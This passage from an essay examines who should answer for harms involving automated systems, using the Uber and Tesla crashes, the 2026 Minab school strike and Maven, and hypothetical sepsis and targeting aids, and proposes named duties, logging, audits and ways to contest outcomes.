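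One county's prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and a prosecutor in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She knew she was supposed to watch the road, and she could have braked, so it was fair to hold her accountable for using the phone. But she had no say over the braking delay, the disabled brakes or the size of the crew, and no individual at Uber faced charges for those decisions.

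In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on, a feature that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone, and as he reached for it, the car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

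In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, and two California juries had sided with the company in other Autopilot cases in 2023, so the verdict doesn't settle how future juries will divide the blame. But it shows that a driver's serious mistake doesn't necessarily excuse the developer. If a developer knows the conditions in which its system is safe and could make the system switch off outside them, it's reasonable to ask why the developer relied on a warning in the manual.

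### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, puts the death toll at 157 or more, including 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite images showing that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016.

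In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible for the attack and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. As of June, the government had publicly said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the findings.

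In mid-October, a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing and there were no updates to announce. But *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report syndicated in The Straits Times, cites officials who said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The findings do not appear to have come out since.

US Central Command used Palantir's Maven targeting platform in the campaign. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that Maven combined intelligence from many sources, identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated attack plans. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack. Neither statement explains how this school came to be a target.

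Nobody has publicly shown that AI chose the school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials who said the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts could be true, since Maven might have recommended a site already on the list. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.

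Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's reply that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to one source, Palantir later built tools to recheck intelligence and flag inaccuracies that reviewers may have missed. This suggests the staff had relied on Maven for a check it did not reliably perform.

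Two other allegations matter more for deciding who should answer:

- An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes.
- Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". This comes from unnamed sources who spoke to CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* and KEYT, a local broadcaster.

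If the missing link was the only failure, the people who approved the target may have had no sign that anything was wrong, and the officials who ran the databases should answer for the failure. If commanders bypassed warnings, they knew of the danger and had the authority to stop, so they should be held accountable regardless of what Maven did. The sources also blame cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for checks. The people who made those decisions should have to explain them too.

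### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for a harm. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns from experience, they can't predict its behaviour even in principle, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

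*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Suppose a weapon decides by itself to kill soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not foresee the decision, the commander did not control it, and nobody can punish a machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

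None of the three cases fits this description well. Uber's engineers could have foreseen that people cross roads away from crossings, and Tesla knew which roads Autopilot was meant for. The alleged failures at Minab involved an old database entry, a missing link and ignored warnings, which have little to do with unpredictable learning.

The argument also treats error rates as if they were as unpredictable as individual errors. The hospital can't predict which patients the sepsis alert will miss, but it knows from testing that the alert will miss about 200 a year. The medical director who accepts that rate can explain the decision and bear its consequences. If no one has measured the rate, the director should answer for using the alert without knowing it.

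Nobody may be to blame for some deaths, even if the army tests the identification aid properly, sets sensible limits and trains its officers, because the aid could still make a rare error that no one could reasonably have caught. People already accept this in medicine when a patient dies from a known complication of a well-performed operation. The surgeon has to explain what happened but has done nothing wrong. Sparrow's objection is stronger for a weapon that nobody can stop, because an army that uses one has given up its last chance to correct such an error.

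In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that the gap exists. Tigard argues that responsibility includes several practices, such as judging someone's character, demanding reasons and imposing sanctions. If one of them doesn't suit a case, another may, and these practices are flexible enough to adapt to new technology. The Tesla verdict supports this view, because the jury had no difficulty dividing responsibility between a driver and a company.

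Minab is a harder case for Tigard because plenty of people could give reasons, but the public has still not received an official explanation. While there usually seem to be enough people who could answer for an automated system, it seems wrong to conclude that one of them will. A deployer has to name these people and start keeping evidence before anything goes wrong.

### Control, scapegoats and oversight on paper

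Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want over weapons. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", its actions must lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its actions. Having a person approve each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of control.

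Uber's car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond properly to a person in its path. If the account of the 2019 note is right, the targeting process at Minab also failed it, because part of the military had the relevant fact but the process did not use it. Evaluators can test for this by entering a new fact in one database, such as a school on a target site, and checking whether it reaches the officer. The tracing condition seems too easy to meet, because one well-informed engineer at the supplier could satisfy it even if the officer who fires knows almost nothing about the aid.

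Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why blame so often falls on that officer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation, despite having had little control over the system. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and their media coverage, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

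The Uber case fits the idea closely, since the only person criminally charged had the least control over the car's design. But Vasquez, the operator, was not blameless, so the term works better as a reason to look for others who share the blame than as a defence. At Minab, blaming "humans" in general could leave junior analysts answering for their commanders' decisions, while blaming AI could protect the commanders who ignored warnings.

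Rules that require human oversight can weaken accountability. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies, which restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, emphasise the human's discretion, or require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people often can't do what these policies expect. A government agency can then reduce scrutiny of a flawed algorithm, without fixing it, by saying that a human makes the final decision.

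Cooper's statement that humans kept the final authority may well be true, but it doesn't reveal whether they had any way of noticing that the target in Minab was a school. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Similarly, the Uber operator's presence made it easier to justify testing an unfinished system on public roads.

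Green proposes replacing human oversight with two stages of institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

The demand for evidence is the stronger part of the proposal, and a planted-error test could supply that evidence. Public approval is harder to arrange for the identification aid, because publishing its weaknesses would help an enemy, but a legislative committee could review the secret results instead. A public hospital could put a summary before its board, with patients' representatives present. Even with good institutions, someone has to decide what to do about each patient or aircraft, so Green's approach should supplement individual accountability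 rather than replace it.

### What the law adds

Command responsibility makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. If an officer fires on an airliner after an honest and reasonable mistake, there may be no crime for which to hold the commander responsible.

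Commanders can still be responsible for their own orders. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding, and a criminal court would need stronger proof against any individual.

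Under **malpractice law**, a clinician is liable if they failed to meet the standard of a reasonably competent professional and that failure caused the harm. Whether a nurse followed or dismissed the sepsis alert would not by itself determine whether she was negligent. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) point out in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. If the AI is better than standard care, patients may then lose some of the benefit. A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be liable for its own failures, such as poor training or staffing.

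**Product liability** concerns the product rather than the clinician. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive makes it easier to sue over a system that outsiders can't inspect. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Developers can be liable for harmful updates and for failing to provide safety updates. A hospital that built its own alert, or substantially modified someone else's, could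 count as the manufacturer.

None of these laws identifies the person who should have prevented a particular harm. A family could receive full compensation from the developer without learning why the hospital left a faulty alert running.

### Who answers for what

The hospital and the army should therefore assign each duty to a named person before deployment:

| Duty | Sepsis alert | Identification aid | What the person answers for |
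|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer's head of safety | The supplier's chief engineer | Accurate test results, known faults and notice of updates |
| Approval | The medical director | The official who accepts the risk | The decision to accept the remaining risk, and the limits on use |
| Deployment | The chief nurse | The commander above the battery | Training, staffing and a working fallback |
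| Monitoring | The patient safety lead | A safety officer outside the chain of command | Noticing worse results and telling someone who can stop the system |
| Each decision | The nurse who responds to the warning, and the doctor who decides on treatment | The officer who fires or holds | A reasonable judgement on the information available at the time |

Each person assigned a duty should sign a one-page description of it and have the power to refuse it if the conditions for doing it properly aren't met. A committee shouldn't be solely responsible for a duty, because its members can each say they relied on the others. The 2026 presidential memorandum on national-security AI has a similar weakness. Kane and Chaudhry note that it requires assurance without identifying which office is responsible or directing money to the work.

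The last row covers only decisions that someone makes, so it leaves out the patients the alert misses. The medical director should answer for accepting the alert's miss rate, and the chief nurse for making sure staff know they still have to look for sepsis themselves.

### What to log

Nobody can judge a decision fairly without knowing what the person saw at the time. For each output, the log should record:

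- the time, the software version and the alarm threshold or other settings
- the inputs and how old they were
- the exact output and any warnings on the screen
- who saw it, when, and how much time they had
- any other evidence they checked
- what they did and, if they rejected the output, why.

The sepsis alert should also log the scores that were too low to trigger a warning, or there will be no record of the patients it missed. Software can record most of this automatically. If nurses dismiss 200 warnings a year and spend 30 seconds giving a reason for each, that adds less than two hours of work a year. An officer with 40 seconds to decide can't stop to type, so the console should record the screen and the radio, and the officer can explain his reasons within an hour of the decision.

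Neither the supplier nor the people involved should be able to alter the deployer's copy of the log. A victim's family should also be able to find out what a system did without a forensic expert. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the car, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose.

### Auditing overrides

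If auditors treat every recorded rejection of an output as a possible mistake, staff will learn to accept everything. Auditors should also examine a random sample of accepted outputs. They should judge each decision before they learn how it turned out, because otherwise a reasonable decision that ended badly can look careless.

About 30% of the sepsis alert's warnings are correct. If nurses dismissed 200 warnings at random, about 60 of those patients would have sepsis. If doctors review the records and find 60 cases, the nurses' judgement is no better than chance. If they find ten, the nurses are mostly dismissing false warnings, though each of the ten missed cases still needs an explanation.

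The identification aid produces too few false "hostile" labels for this comparison, so auditors can look at timing instead. If a radio call takes at least 15 seconds and an officer usually confirms labels within three, he is usually confirming them without making the call. The auditors should then find out whether he is careless, believes the aid is always right, or has a commander who complains about delays.

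Auditors should use the same five conditions before they blame anyone. During the supervised trial, nurses were late to 12 of the 60 patients flagged at night. If the log shows that they were dealing with another emergency in nine of those cases, the chief nurse has to answer for the staffing. Auditors should also compare what happens to people who wrongly reject an output with what happens to people who wrongly accept one. If only the first group faces discipline, refusing carries a penalty in practice, regardless of the written policy.

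Decisions to bypass a safety warning need closer control, so the system should require a named person, a specific reason and an expiry time for each one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 proposed targets carry a warning about old intelligence, and commanders bypass 390 of the warnings. At that rate, commanders are no longer judging each case individually. An auditor should report the pattern the same day to a more senior commander who has the power to suspend those strikes until someone rechecks the targets.

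### How affected people can contest an outcome

Patients need a way to object while there is still time to help them. In England, hospitals that have adopted Martha's Rule let patients and families ask for an urgent review by a different clinical team if they think someone is getting worse. The hospital could use the same arrangement for the sepsis alert, but require the reviewing doctor to examine the patient before looking at the score, because a low score would otherwise be an easy reason to dismiss the family's concern.

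After serious harm, the family should be able to get the relevant part of the log, an explanation in plain language and a review by someone outside the hospital. They can't rely on the EU AI Act for this, because its right to an explanation covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it would not cover an alert that is high-risk only as a medical device.

An airliner's crew has even less time and may not know that their aircraft has been labelled "hostile". The army can warn pilots about the area in advance and call them on the international emergency frequency before firing. The call takes a few seconds but gives the people on board their only chance to correct the mistake.

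If the battery shoots down a civilian aircraft, the army's outside investigators should have a deadline for publishing what they can. The US safety board published preliminary facts about two months after the Uber crash and a full report the following year. A narrower rule for Minab, in the House version of the defence policy bill, would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could still delay by not declaring the report complete, so the deadline should run from the date of the strike.
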